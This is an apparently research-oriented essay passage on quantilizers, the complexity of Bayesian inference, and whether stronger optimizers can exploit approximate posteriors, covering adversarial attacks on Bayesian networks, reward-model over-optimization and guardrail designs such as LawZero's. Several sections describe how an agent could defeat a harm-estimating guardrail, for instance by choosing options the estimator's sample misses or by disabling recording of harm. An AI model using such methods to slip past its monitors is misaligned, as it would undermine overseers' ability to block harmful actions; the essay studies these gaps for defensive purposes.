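Limiting search reduces performance, and people may not accept that for long. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argued that it will always be tempting to let a system optimize slightly more. Each increase would add little risk, but people might not notice that they had gone too far until the damage was done. The reply was that the temptation should be weaker if q is based on measured error than if someone picks it by hand. A measured value gives designers a reason to stop at a particular point, but it doesn't remove the incentive to go further. The essay predicts that the method will severely limit capabilities until there are much better ways of learning what people value.

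Limits on error can also be much higher than the real error. The essay cites a theoretical limit of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose error was estimated at 1.8%. A designer who relied on that limit would set q about nine times as high as necessary. Held-out data usually give a tighter limit, but only for options like those in the data.

The other objection is that a quantilizer needs a distribution that people can already trust. The essay suggests a model of human behaviour, or any set of plans whose outcomes people can judge. This is reasonable for doing somewhat better at tasks that people already do fairly safely, but it helps less with finding something that people would almost never think of. If only one trusted plan in a million is good enough, q has to be about a millionth. Keeping the expected harm below 0.1 then requires a trusted distribution whose expected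 harm is at most one in ten million.

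## Whether Bayesian inference can be done or approximated in reasonable time

A quantilizer can work with inaccurate scores, but only by limiting its search. An evaluator that could compute nearly exact posterior expectations for every option would not need that limit, so it matters how much computation those expectations require. Researchers have mostly studied this question for Bayesian networks, which build a large probability distribution out of small tables.

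A Bayesian network consists of variables and arrows, usually drawn from causes to effects. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and a table gives the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of the network is the product of the matching table entries:

$$\Pr[X_1,\dots,X_n]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr[X_i\mid \text{parents of } X_i].$$

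Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Then 0.9% of people are ill and test positive, and 4.95% are healthy and test positive, so the posterior probability of disease after a positive test is 0.9/5.85, or about 15%. This calculation sums two cases, ill and healthy. With 100 yes-or-no variables, the obvious method may have to sum up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

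### Writing a logic puzzle as a network

Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃)". It becomes a network in three steps:

1. Add a variable for each x, with no parents and a probability of 1/2 of being true.
2. Add a variable for each bracket, with arrows from the x's it mentions. Its table makes it true exactly when the bracket holds.
3. Add a variable A that is true exactly when both brackets are true. (A longer formula needs a chain of such "and" variables, to keep the tables small.)

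The three x's have eight equally likely assignments, and four of them satisfy the formula, so A is true with probability 4/8. In three of those four assignments x₁ is true, so the posterior probability that x₁ is true given that A is true is 3/4. Computing a posterior in such a network therefore means counting satisfying assignments.

Deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including factoring. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP). Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that in 1990 Gregory Cooper encoded such formulas as Bayesian networks to prove that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at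 least as hard as every problem in NP.

In 1996 Dan Roth proved that exact inference is also #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula made from "and" and "or" without "not", but Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* shows that counting all the satisfying assignments of such formulas is intractable.

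### Settling for an approximate answer

Approximation is easy if there is no evidence to account for. One can run the network forwards, sampling each variable after its parents, and record how often the event of interest occurs. About 18,500 runs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability 95% of the time, however large the network is.

Evidence changes this, because the only runs that count are those that agree with it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to approximate a posterior probability to within a fixed error. A short construction shows why. Take any formula F, add a new variable y, and let the evidence be that one of two things holds: either y is true and F is satisfied, or y is false and every x is true. If F has k satisfying assignments, then k settings with y true fit the evidence, and one with y false does. The posterior probability of y is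 therefore

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 0 if F has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. An estimate within 0.2 would reveal which. Ten spare variables, free when y is true and forced to be true when y is false, multiply k by 1,024 and push the upper value above 0.999. Now even an estimate that is off by 0.49 settles whether F has a solution. Always answering 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic method is guaranteed to do much better than that on every network. Dagum and Luby showed that random choices don't help either, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm.

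Approximating a probability is no easier when the error must be small relative to the probability itself. A simulation then needs more runs as the probability shrinks, and Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard even to tell whether the number of runs needed is finite.

These proofs use probability tables that contain zeros and ones. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby therefore studied networks without extreme probabilities, where a change in a variable's parents can alter the probability of each of its values only by a limited factor. They found an efficient randomized algorithm for these networks, and Huggins concludes that nearly deterministic variables cause the difficulty.

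Approximate inference can be hard even when no table entry is extreme, if the evaluator has a lot of evidence. Suppose each clause of a formula has 50 noisy sensors, each of which reads "true" with probability 0.9 if the clause holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. If all the sensors read "true", a setting of the variables that breaks even one clause is at least 9⁵⁰ times (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) less probable than one that satisfies them all. With 100 true-or-false variables there are only about 10³⁰ settings, so almost all of the posterior weight is on the satisfying settings, if there are any. Sampling from this posterior would therefore solve the problem of finding one. A guarantee of fast approximation that only rules out extreme table entries can therefore apply only when few variables are observed.

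### Networks that are nearly trees

Exact inference is fast when the network is shaped like a tree and no variable has many parents. Treewidth measures how far a network is from this shape. It is defined on the graph made by ignoring the directions of the arrows and linking every pair of parents that share a child. The variables in this graph are put into overlapping groups arranged in a tree, so that every linked pair appears together in some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected in the tree. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group smallest.

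The usual exact algorithm keeps one table per group of variables. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, it needs at most about 1,000 tables of 64 entries each. At a treewidth of 50, a single table can have 2⁵¹ entries, or about 2 quadrillion.

In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm can do fast inference on arbitrary networks of large treewidth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per bracket has a solution takes time exponential in n. They translated constraint problems, in which one must choose values so that certain pairs are compatible, into inference problems. A single "and" variable with every constraint as a parent would link all the constraints to one another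 and greatly increase the treewidth, so they spread several "and" variables along the tree of groups, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast inference algorithm for networks of large treewidth would then solve constraint problems faster than the hypothesis allows.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis that the bound depends on. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. The translation from constraints to networks is unconditional, so any replacement bound for constraint problems would carry over to networks. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) begins to recover similar bounds from a weaker assumption. Separately, a recent conjecture suggests that deterministic inference algorithms need memory exponential in the treewidth, according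 to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022).

### Hard cases and typical cases

An NP-hardness proof is a worst-case result. It implies that no efficient algorithm handles every network unless P = NP, but the networks people build might all be easy, and an evaluator needs to know how hard inference is on the data it is likely to receive.

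Blanc and colleagues describe a barrier to deriving the hardness of learning from NP-hardness. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found in 2008 that certain standard kinds of proof cannot do this without consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Blanc and colleagues got around this by limiting the number of examples in their puzzle task. If some problems in NP have no efficient randomized algorithm, no efficient learner can manage that task with on the order of log n examples. Their sharper result, for a learner with a small fraction of n examples, assumed a randomized form of the refuted hypothesis.

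### Sampling the hidden causes of typical data

For typical data, the existence of one-way functions determines whether Bayesian inference can be done or approximated in reasonable time. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved the central theorem in 1989, and *Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) gives a modern statement of it.

Let S be any efficient simulation, which turns a string r of random bits into data x. For example, S might use some of the bits to draw a patient's disease and the rest to draw the symptoms. Given x, the posterior over r is uniform over all the strings that lead to x, so picking one of these at random is posterior sampling, and it also gives a random draw of the hidden disease. If one-way functions do not exist, then for any δ that shrinks polynomially there is an efficient algorithm I such that

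$$\bigl(r,\;S(r)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\bigl(I(S(r)),\;S(r)\bigr)$$

have distributions within δ of each other. No test, however slow, can then distinguish the real hidden causes from the sampled ones with an advantage of more than δ.

This doesn't follow immediately, because inverting S only means finding some string that leads to x, and an inverter might return the same one every time. The proof makes the answers vary by using a hash, a function that scrambles r. Suppose 1,024 strings lead to x. The sampler picks 15 bits at random and uses the inverter to look for a string that leads to x and whose hash begins with those bits. Each of the 1,024 strings qualifies with probability 1 in 32,768, so about one attempt in 32 has an answer, and that answer is about equally likely to be any of the 1,024. The sampler repeats this with fresh bits until it succeeds. Since S combined with a hash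 is still easy to compute, it too has an efficient inverter if one-way functions don't exist. The sampler works without being given the number 1,024, because it can start with more hash bits and drop them one at a time until the inverter begins to find answers.

An evaluator could estimate the posterior expectation of an option's true value by averaging that value over many posterior samples. So if one-way functions did not exist, efficient Bayesian evaluators would do well on typical data from any process they could simulate.

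Conversely, if one-way functions exist, some posteriors cannot be sampled efficiently. Suppose a simulation draws a random s and outputs f(s), where f is a one-way function. Anyone who could efficiently sample from the posterior over s given that output could invert f. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the full equivalence, with the proviso that the absence of one-way functions guarantees a sampler only for infinitely many problem sizes, and perhaps not for all of them. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects the same question to data compression. Efficient posterior sampling is impossible in general exactly when computing the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string is moderately hard on average.

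*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor works for every efficiently generated sequence of ordinary, non-quantum data, even if it sees polynomially many observations and may make a constant amount of error. In that case, no Bayesian evaluator that runs in reasonable time can handle every process, even on typical data and with a perfect prior. This doesn't show that any particular process, such as the one that produces emails or business plans, is hard to predict.

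In the favourable half of the theorem, the error δ is an average over data that the simulation produces, so the theorem doesn't protect against an adversary who picks the data. The evaluator could treat the adversary's search as part of the simulation, and the theorem would still supply a sampler, but that sampler may take much longer to run than the search. If one-way functions don't exist, then, an evaluator is more clearly protected against weaker optimizers than against stronger ones.

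### Posterior sampling with diffusion models

The simulation that outputs f(s) is unrealistic. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) brings the result closer to practice. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Its network learns the "smoothed scores", which indicate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Drawing a new image this way is provably fast. But people often want to sample from a posterior instead, for example to get a plausible complete image given a blurred or partial one.

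There were good reasons to expect this to be fast too. Rejection sampling, which generates images until one matches the measurements, already gives accurate answers, but it is slow. If each of 20 measurements independently matches one time in ten, it takes about 10²⁰ attempts.

Gupta and colleagues first considered data that consist of s followed by f(s), where f is one-way. Such data are easy to generate, but recovering s from f(s) requires inverting f. However, a network of reasonable size might be unable to represent the smoothed scores, in which case the difficulty would come from the model rather than from conditioning. They therefore encoded each bit of f(s) in the fine detail of a number drawn from a bell curve. The number is a multiple of a tiny spacing ε if the bit is +1, and falls halfway between two multiples if the bit is −1. The scores are easy to compute under heavy noise, because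 it blurs both patterns into the same smooth curve, and under light noise, because it is still clear which s produced the data.

For this distribution, a network of polynomial size represents the scores well and generates new samples quickly, but posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time if one-way functions exist. This holds even for a sampler that may be somewhat inaccurate and may fail on a tenth of the measurements. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is close to the best method in general. Particle filtering, which tracks many candidate images at once and becomes exact as their number grows, would then need exponentially many candidates. An evaluator can therefore have a good model of its data and still be unable to condition on its observations in polynomial time.

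### Reasons for optimism

People do Bayesian inference on large problems every day and are often happy with the results. *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes inference as almost certainly intractable in general and offers a simulation method that is efficient in many circumstances. Restricting the model, for example to low treewidth, also helps. There are now three broad families of approximation.

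Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it is more likely to accept if the change raises the posterior probability. In the long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The method works well when good hypotheses are near other good ones. That isn't the case in the factoring bet, where a pair of numbers whose product is almost N has a posterior probability of zero, like any other wrong pair, so finding one doesn't help the search find the right pair.

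Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and look for the member closest to the posterior. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* says that this succeeds only if the family contains a good approximation and the method finds it. Suppose exactly one of two causes is present, each with probability 1/2, and the family treats the causes as independent. Any member that gives no weight to the impossible cases "both" and "neither" must assign probability 1 to one cause and 0 to the other. The usual measure of closeness rules out all other members, so the method returns one of these even though the correct probability of each cause is 1/2.

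Amortized inference trains a neural network on simulated pairs of causes and data, so that it can later estimate the posterior for new data in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to estimate the posterior over theories, which would likewise make each query fast. Both approaches move computation from queries to training rather than eliminating it. If f is a one-way function, no efficient training procedure can succeed on pairs of s and f(s), because it would provide an efficient way to invert f.

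### Why approximation alone is not enough

Cognitive scientists had an earlier version of this dispute. Many of them model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics objected that brains could not carry out intractable computations, these modelers often replied that brains approximate the inference. In their 2011 letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued that this reply has no mathematical basis.

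The most probable explanation of some observations is the setting of all the hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding a setting whose probability is close to the highest. For any fixed q between 0 and 1, finding a setting with a posterior probability of at least q is also NP-hard. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows similarly that several popular relaxations of counting satisfying assignments bring no real gain in efficiency in the complexity-theoretic sense.

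Approximate methods often run fast and give good answers, but Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this happens only on inputs for which the computation is tractable. A modeller should therefore say what restriction makes the inputs easy and argue that it holds. Bounded treewidth is one such restriction, and it makes even exact inference tractable. Kwisthout (2016) acknowledges in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that less is known about which restrictions make approximation easy when exact inference remains hard.

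This demand seems right for a bounded evaluator too, though it is harder to meet. A cognitive scientist can study the situations people face and check whether the restriction holds there. An evaluator whose inputs come from an optimizer has no reason to expect them to satisfy the restriction, so it would have to enforce the restriction itself, for example by refusing to score any option whose network has a large treewidth.

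## Whether a stronger optimizer can exploit an approximate posterior

An evaluator that can't compute its posterior exactly can average over a sample of hypotheses drawn from it. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.001, and some option causes a loss of 10,000 if that hypothesis is true and no loss otherwise. The option's expected loss is 10. But a sample of 1,000 hypotheses omits this one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a sample of 100 omits it with probability 0.90. When the sample omits it, the evaluator estimates the expected loss as 0.

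If nobody chose the option with the sample in mind, the errors average out to zero. With 100 draws, the estimated cost is 0 about 90% of the time and at least 100 otherwise, and its mean is exactly 10, the true expected cost. But an optimizer that can see the sample can look for an option whose cost is missing from it. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses of this kind, each with its own option that is costly only if the hypothesis is true. A sample of 1,000 draws misses about 37 of them on average, and the chance that it misses none is below 1 in 10¹⁹, so the optimizer can almost always find such an option. If the option also brings a benefit of 1, it scores 1 even though its expected value is −9. An optimizer that can't see the sample can still learn about it by submitting options and looking at their scores.

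More draws help up to a point. About 9,200 draws would include all 100 hypotheses with probability 99%. But an option that loses a million under a hypothesis with weight 0.00001 also has an expected loss of 10, and sampling that hypothesis takes 100 times as many draws. No fixed number of draws is enough unless there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be.

The evaluator could also draw a fresh sample after the optimizer has committed to an option, just as Freivalds' check chooses its random bits after the optimizer announces the product. The chosen option's score is then right on average. With only 100 draws, though, the sample still misses the loss nine times in ten, so an evaluator that accepts every option with a positive score will usually accept this one, and the optimizer can try again if the evaluator refuses.

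### Too little spread and shared errors

More draws don't help if the sample comes from the wrong distribution. Variational approximations, for example, are often too narrow. Suppose the posterior for two quantities is jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.87. The best approximation that treats them as independent, by the usual measure of closeness, gives each a standard deviation of only about 0.5. An option that costs 10,000 if the first quantity is more than 3 above its mean then has an expected cost of about 13.50 under the true posterior and about 0.00001 under the approximation.

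An ensemble approximates the posterior with several models trained separately on the same data. Let the error of model i on some option be b + uᵢ, where b is common to all the models and the uᵢ are independent. Averaging K models divides the variance of the independent part by K but does not change b. Disagreement between the models depends only on the uᵢ, so an option on which they all make the same mistake looks safe. An optimizer that searches for high scores with little disagreement will tend to find options where b is large.

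### The dispute over Bayesian neural networks

Researchers have argued about whether averaging over a posterior protects image classifiers from attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that increases this error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones.

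In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that these gradients cancel under the true posterior, in the limit of unlimited data and very wide networks. Real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that is right everywhere on this surface has no slope along it, so any slope must point away from it. The data don't constrain the slope in those directions, so for every network with a slope v at some image, another network fits the data equally well and has the slope −v. If the two networks have equal prior probability, they get equal posterior weight and their slopes cancel.

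Such pairs alone do not prove that everything cancels. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) called the earlier result a conjecture and proved it for data on a flat surface. They also checked it on data along a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for the best Bayesian network and 0.123 for an ordinary one.

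Even where the theorem holds, its protection is limited. It covers the slope only at the data points, so an attacker can start the search a short distance away, where the slope need not be zero. A zero slope also hides only the direction of a bad input, and an optimizer with computation to spare can search without gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks and requires the true posterior, though in their experiments Bayesian networks also resisted one gradient-free attack better than ordinary networks did.

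In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the experiments meant to support the theory, though they did not contest the theory itself. On handwritten digits, the reported accuracy under PGD attack was 97.0% for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate sampling method, and 93.8% for a variational method. After corrections, these figures fell to 2.19% and 0.07%.

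The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks, when it should have used the gradient of their averaged prediction. Numerical overflow also set many gradients to zero. The code mistakenly applied softmax twice, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. With ten classes, the second application reduces a probability of 100% to about 23%, which distorts the signal the attack relies on.

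Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods. The table gives the percentage of images that a small network classified correctly before and after a PGD attack, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

| Method | Digits | Digits, attacked | Clothing | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 |
| Dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 |
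| Variational, over weights | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 |

The accuracy of larger networks trained on colour photographs with the three less compute-intensive methods fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5%. Random guessing would score 10% on any of these tasks. The Bayesian networks showed no significant advantage under weaker attacks either. In 2018, Gal and Smith measured a large advantage for HMC, but they used a different attack.

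A Bayesian network that misclassifies an attacked image could still be useful if its uncertainty were high. Feng and colleagues mixed attacked and unaltered images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% on this measure, a random one 50%, and the worst possible one 12.5%. Against an attack that also aimed for low uncertainty, HMC, the better approximation of the posterior, scored 60% on digits and 41% on clothing, while the other methods scored between 18% and 29%. HMC was therefore harder to fool, but still not much use as a detector. It is also so slow that they could test it only on a network with 100,000 weights, so its performance on larger networks is unknown.

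In their revised text, Bortolussi and colleagues report more modest figures, for changes to the digits that are a third as large. PGD failed on 86% of digits for HMC, 51% for the variational method and 33% for an ordinary network. The attack, as they describe it, still averages the gradients of individual networks, which Feng and colleagues consider too weak a test. I therefore put more weight on the corrected results, at least for networks of practical size.

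Even an exact posterior can fail if the evaluator doesn't allow for tampering. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops attacks that need only samples from the model's predictions and can shift either the average prediction or the stated uncertainty. One test case is a linear model whose posterior has an exact formula. The outcome is −1 times one feature plus 2 times another, plus noise. If both features are 0, the model predicts about 0. An attacker who wants a prediction of 3 can change the reported values to −0.6 and 1.2. That prediction would be right for a case that really had those features, but the attacker has changed only the reported values.

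More computation would not fix this, because the evaluator's model does not include the possibility that someone altered the input. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) adds this possibility by training variational networks on simulated attackers, and tests the networks against the attack that Feng and colleagues designed to lower uncertainty. An optimizer unlike the simulated attackers could still find gaps.

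### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers can also test this with language models, where the optimizer writes whole answers instead of altering pixels. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then tune a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Several reward models that fit the same choices equally well form an approximate posterior over what people prefer.

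Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the "true" score of every answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its choices, and in some runs flipped 25% of the choices to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

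One optimizer, best-of-n, generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score. As n grew, the true score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it fell with the plain mean when the choices were noisy. The ensembles' final true scores were about 30% higher than those of single models without noise, and up to about 75% higher with noise.

The other optimizer was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Here the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also took a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. The difference between the two optimizers makes sense, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, which is the same kind of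 limit a quantilizer has. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human choices and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out choices. Yet when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

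This diversity improved results on summaries of online posts. According to a larger reward model, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a starting model and 90% for one with five different starting models. Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the optimized score kept rising, most often with single reward models and least often with the more diverse ensembles.

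But some faults survived in every ensemble, because all the members rewarded them:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the training data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After optimization, about half were.
- Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original post.
- Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

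Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their automatic judges may have had a similar problem, since a judge that had not been trained on the same human choices detected more over-optimization than the one that had.

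### Penalizing uncertainty

Recent theory is consistent with these experiments. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimized language model converges to the model that is best for the ensemble's average reward. This model is also best for the true reward if the members' errors cancel on average, but if the members share a bias, it is best for the biased reward instead.

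The usual remedy is pessimism, which means giving uncertain options lower scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but much more uncertainty. Standard methods pick the uncertain action because they treat the estimate as exact, even though the other action is the more sensible choice.

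*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over rewards r. One of its two justifications is a form of robust optimization, which considers every distribution near the estimated one and charges for distance. The standard formula for the resulting score is

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta r}\right],$$

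where a larger η means more caution. If the rewards follow a bell curve, this equals the mean minus η/2 times the variance, much like the penalty that Coste and colleagues used.

This remedy amplifies only the risks that the approximation includes. With η = 0.001, the option that loses 10,000 with probability 0.001 scores about −3,137, far below its expected value of −10. But if the sample missed the hypothesis, the estimated distribution gives the loss zero probability, and the formula returns 0.

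A penalty that doesn't rely on the estimated distribution may do better. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of answers the language model gave before optimization. This can catch an unusual answer that every ensemble member overrates, but it also penalizes good answers that are unusual and misses bad ones that look ordinary.

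### Estimators that improve with computation

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed an estimator that gets closer to the true posterior with more computation. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he started from the danger of confidently wrong predictions about harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a neural network trained to average the predictions of all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, plans to use such a system as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

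*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for its safety. Let h(Q) be the harm over a whole course of action when the guardrail uses the predictor Q. If Q_t is the predictor after t steps of training and P is the exact posterior, then

$$h(Q_t)\;\longrightarrow\;h(P)\;\le\;h_{\text{max}}\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where h_max is the most harm that counts as safe. The convergence follows from the predictor's approach to the posterior. The inequality is an assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. A stronger theorem covers every step of training, not just the limit, but needs an extra condition on the predictor, and the paper invites readers who doubt that condition to fall back on the limit.

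According to LawZero, the argument addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. Missing a hypothesis is one such mistake, and an agent that searches for these mistakes can make a rare one happen regularly. Bengio and colleagues worried about these loopholes and left open how to correct for them.

They also describe a case in which dropping a hypothesis would be especially dangerous. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If an approximation kept only the second theory, a guardrail using it would not flag an action that disabled the recording. A sufficiently cautious guardrail with the exact posterior would still take both theories into account.

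An estimator can converge to the right value for every option and still have a large error on the option the agent chooses. For example, an estimator over an infinite list of options might overrate only option t after t steps. Its error on each option disappears after that option's step, but there is always an overrated option for the agent to choose. For safety, the largest error among the options the agent can reach must shrink. Dagum and Luby's hardness result implies that no efficient estimator can guarantee this for every Bayesian network, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm.

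Limiting the agent's search, as a quantilizer does, gives a weaker bound that covers only the average error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions optimization will move toward, and accuracy on existing data doesn't establish this.

Without such a restriction, even an estimator that is right on average can be exploited. Suppose a public list contains a million products of two large random primes, and option i causes harm only if the smaller prime of the i-th product ends in 123457. About one large prime in 400,000 does, so an estimator that can't factor the products gives every option a 0.00025% risk of harm. A guardrail that blocks only options with a risk above 1% would allow them all. An agent that can factor the products will find two or three harmful options on average, and can knowingly choose one. A guardrail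 that assumed the worst about every unfactored product would block the whole list. Giving the estimator more computation solves the problem only once it can factor the products too.

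## Whether the hardness assumptions hold

Most of the impossibility results in earlier sections depend on an unproved assumption that some problem is computationally hard. For example, an agent can use its ability to factor large numbers to defeat a harm estimator only if the estimator can't factor them too, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. These assumptions differ in strength. In 2026, AI systems refuted one of them and found attacks that bear on others.

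| Assumption | What it claims | Results that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing unproved | Statistical query algorithms can't learn robustly on the hidden-directions task; no test reliably detects planted collisions |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm | No efficient method handles inference, exact or approximate, on every Bayesian network |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Solving logic formulas with three variables per bracket takes exponential time | Inference is slow on networks of large treewidth; learners with too few examples need exponential time |
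| One-way functions | Some function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs | Some posteriors resist efficient sampling; queries can't reveal a signature backdoor; some robust classifiers are efficient but unlearnable |
| Factoring | No efficient algorithm factors the product of two large random primes | The factoring bet; Fortnow and Vohra's fast test of forecasters |
| Noisy parities | No efficient algorithm finds a hidden parity rule when some of the answers are wrong | A learner who can model the data perfectly still can't learn a robust classifier |
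| Lattice problems | No efficient algorithm finds approximately short vectors in a high-dimensional grid | The weights can't reveal a random Fourier feature backdoor; outsiders can't find planted collisions |
| Sparse principal components | No efficient algorithm detects extra variation along a secret direction that involves few coordinates | The weights can't reveal a backdoor in a ReLU layer |
| Program obfuscation | An efficient method can make any two programs of equal size and identical behaviour indistinguishable | Any training algorithm can hide a backdoor, if the trainer obfuscates the model |

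### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). Later algorithms reduced the 0.69, but if the hypothesis is true, no sequence of improvements can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

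OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in

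$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, for any fixed limit on the number of variables per bracket. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c. A proof in the proof-checking language Lean establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to help verify and study the result. Within a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

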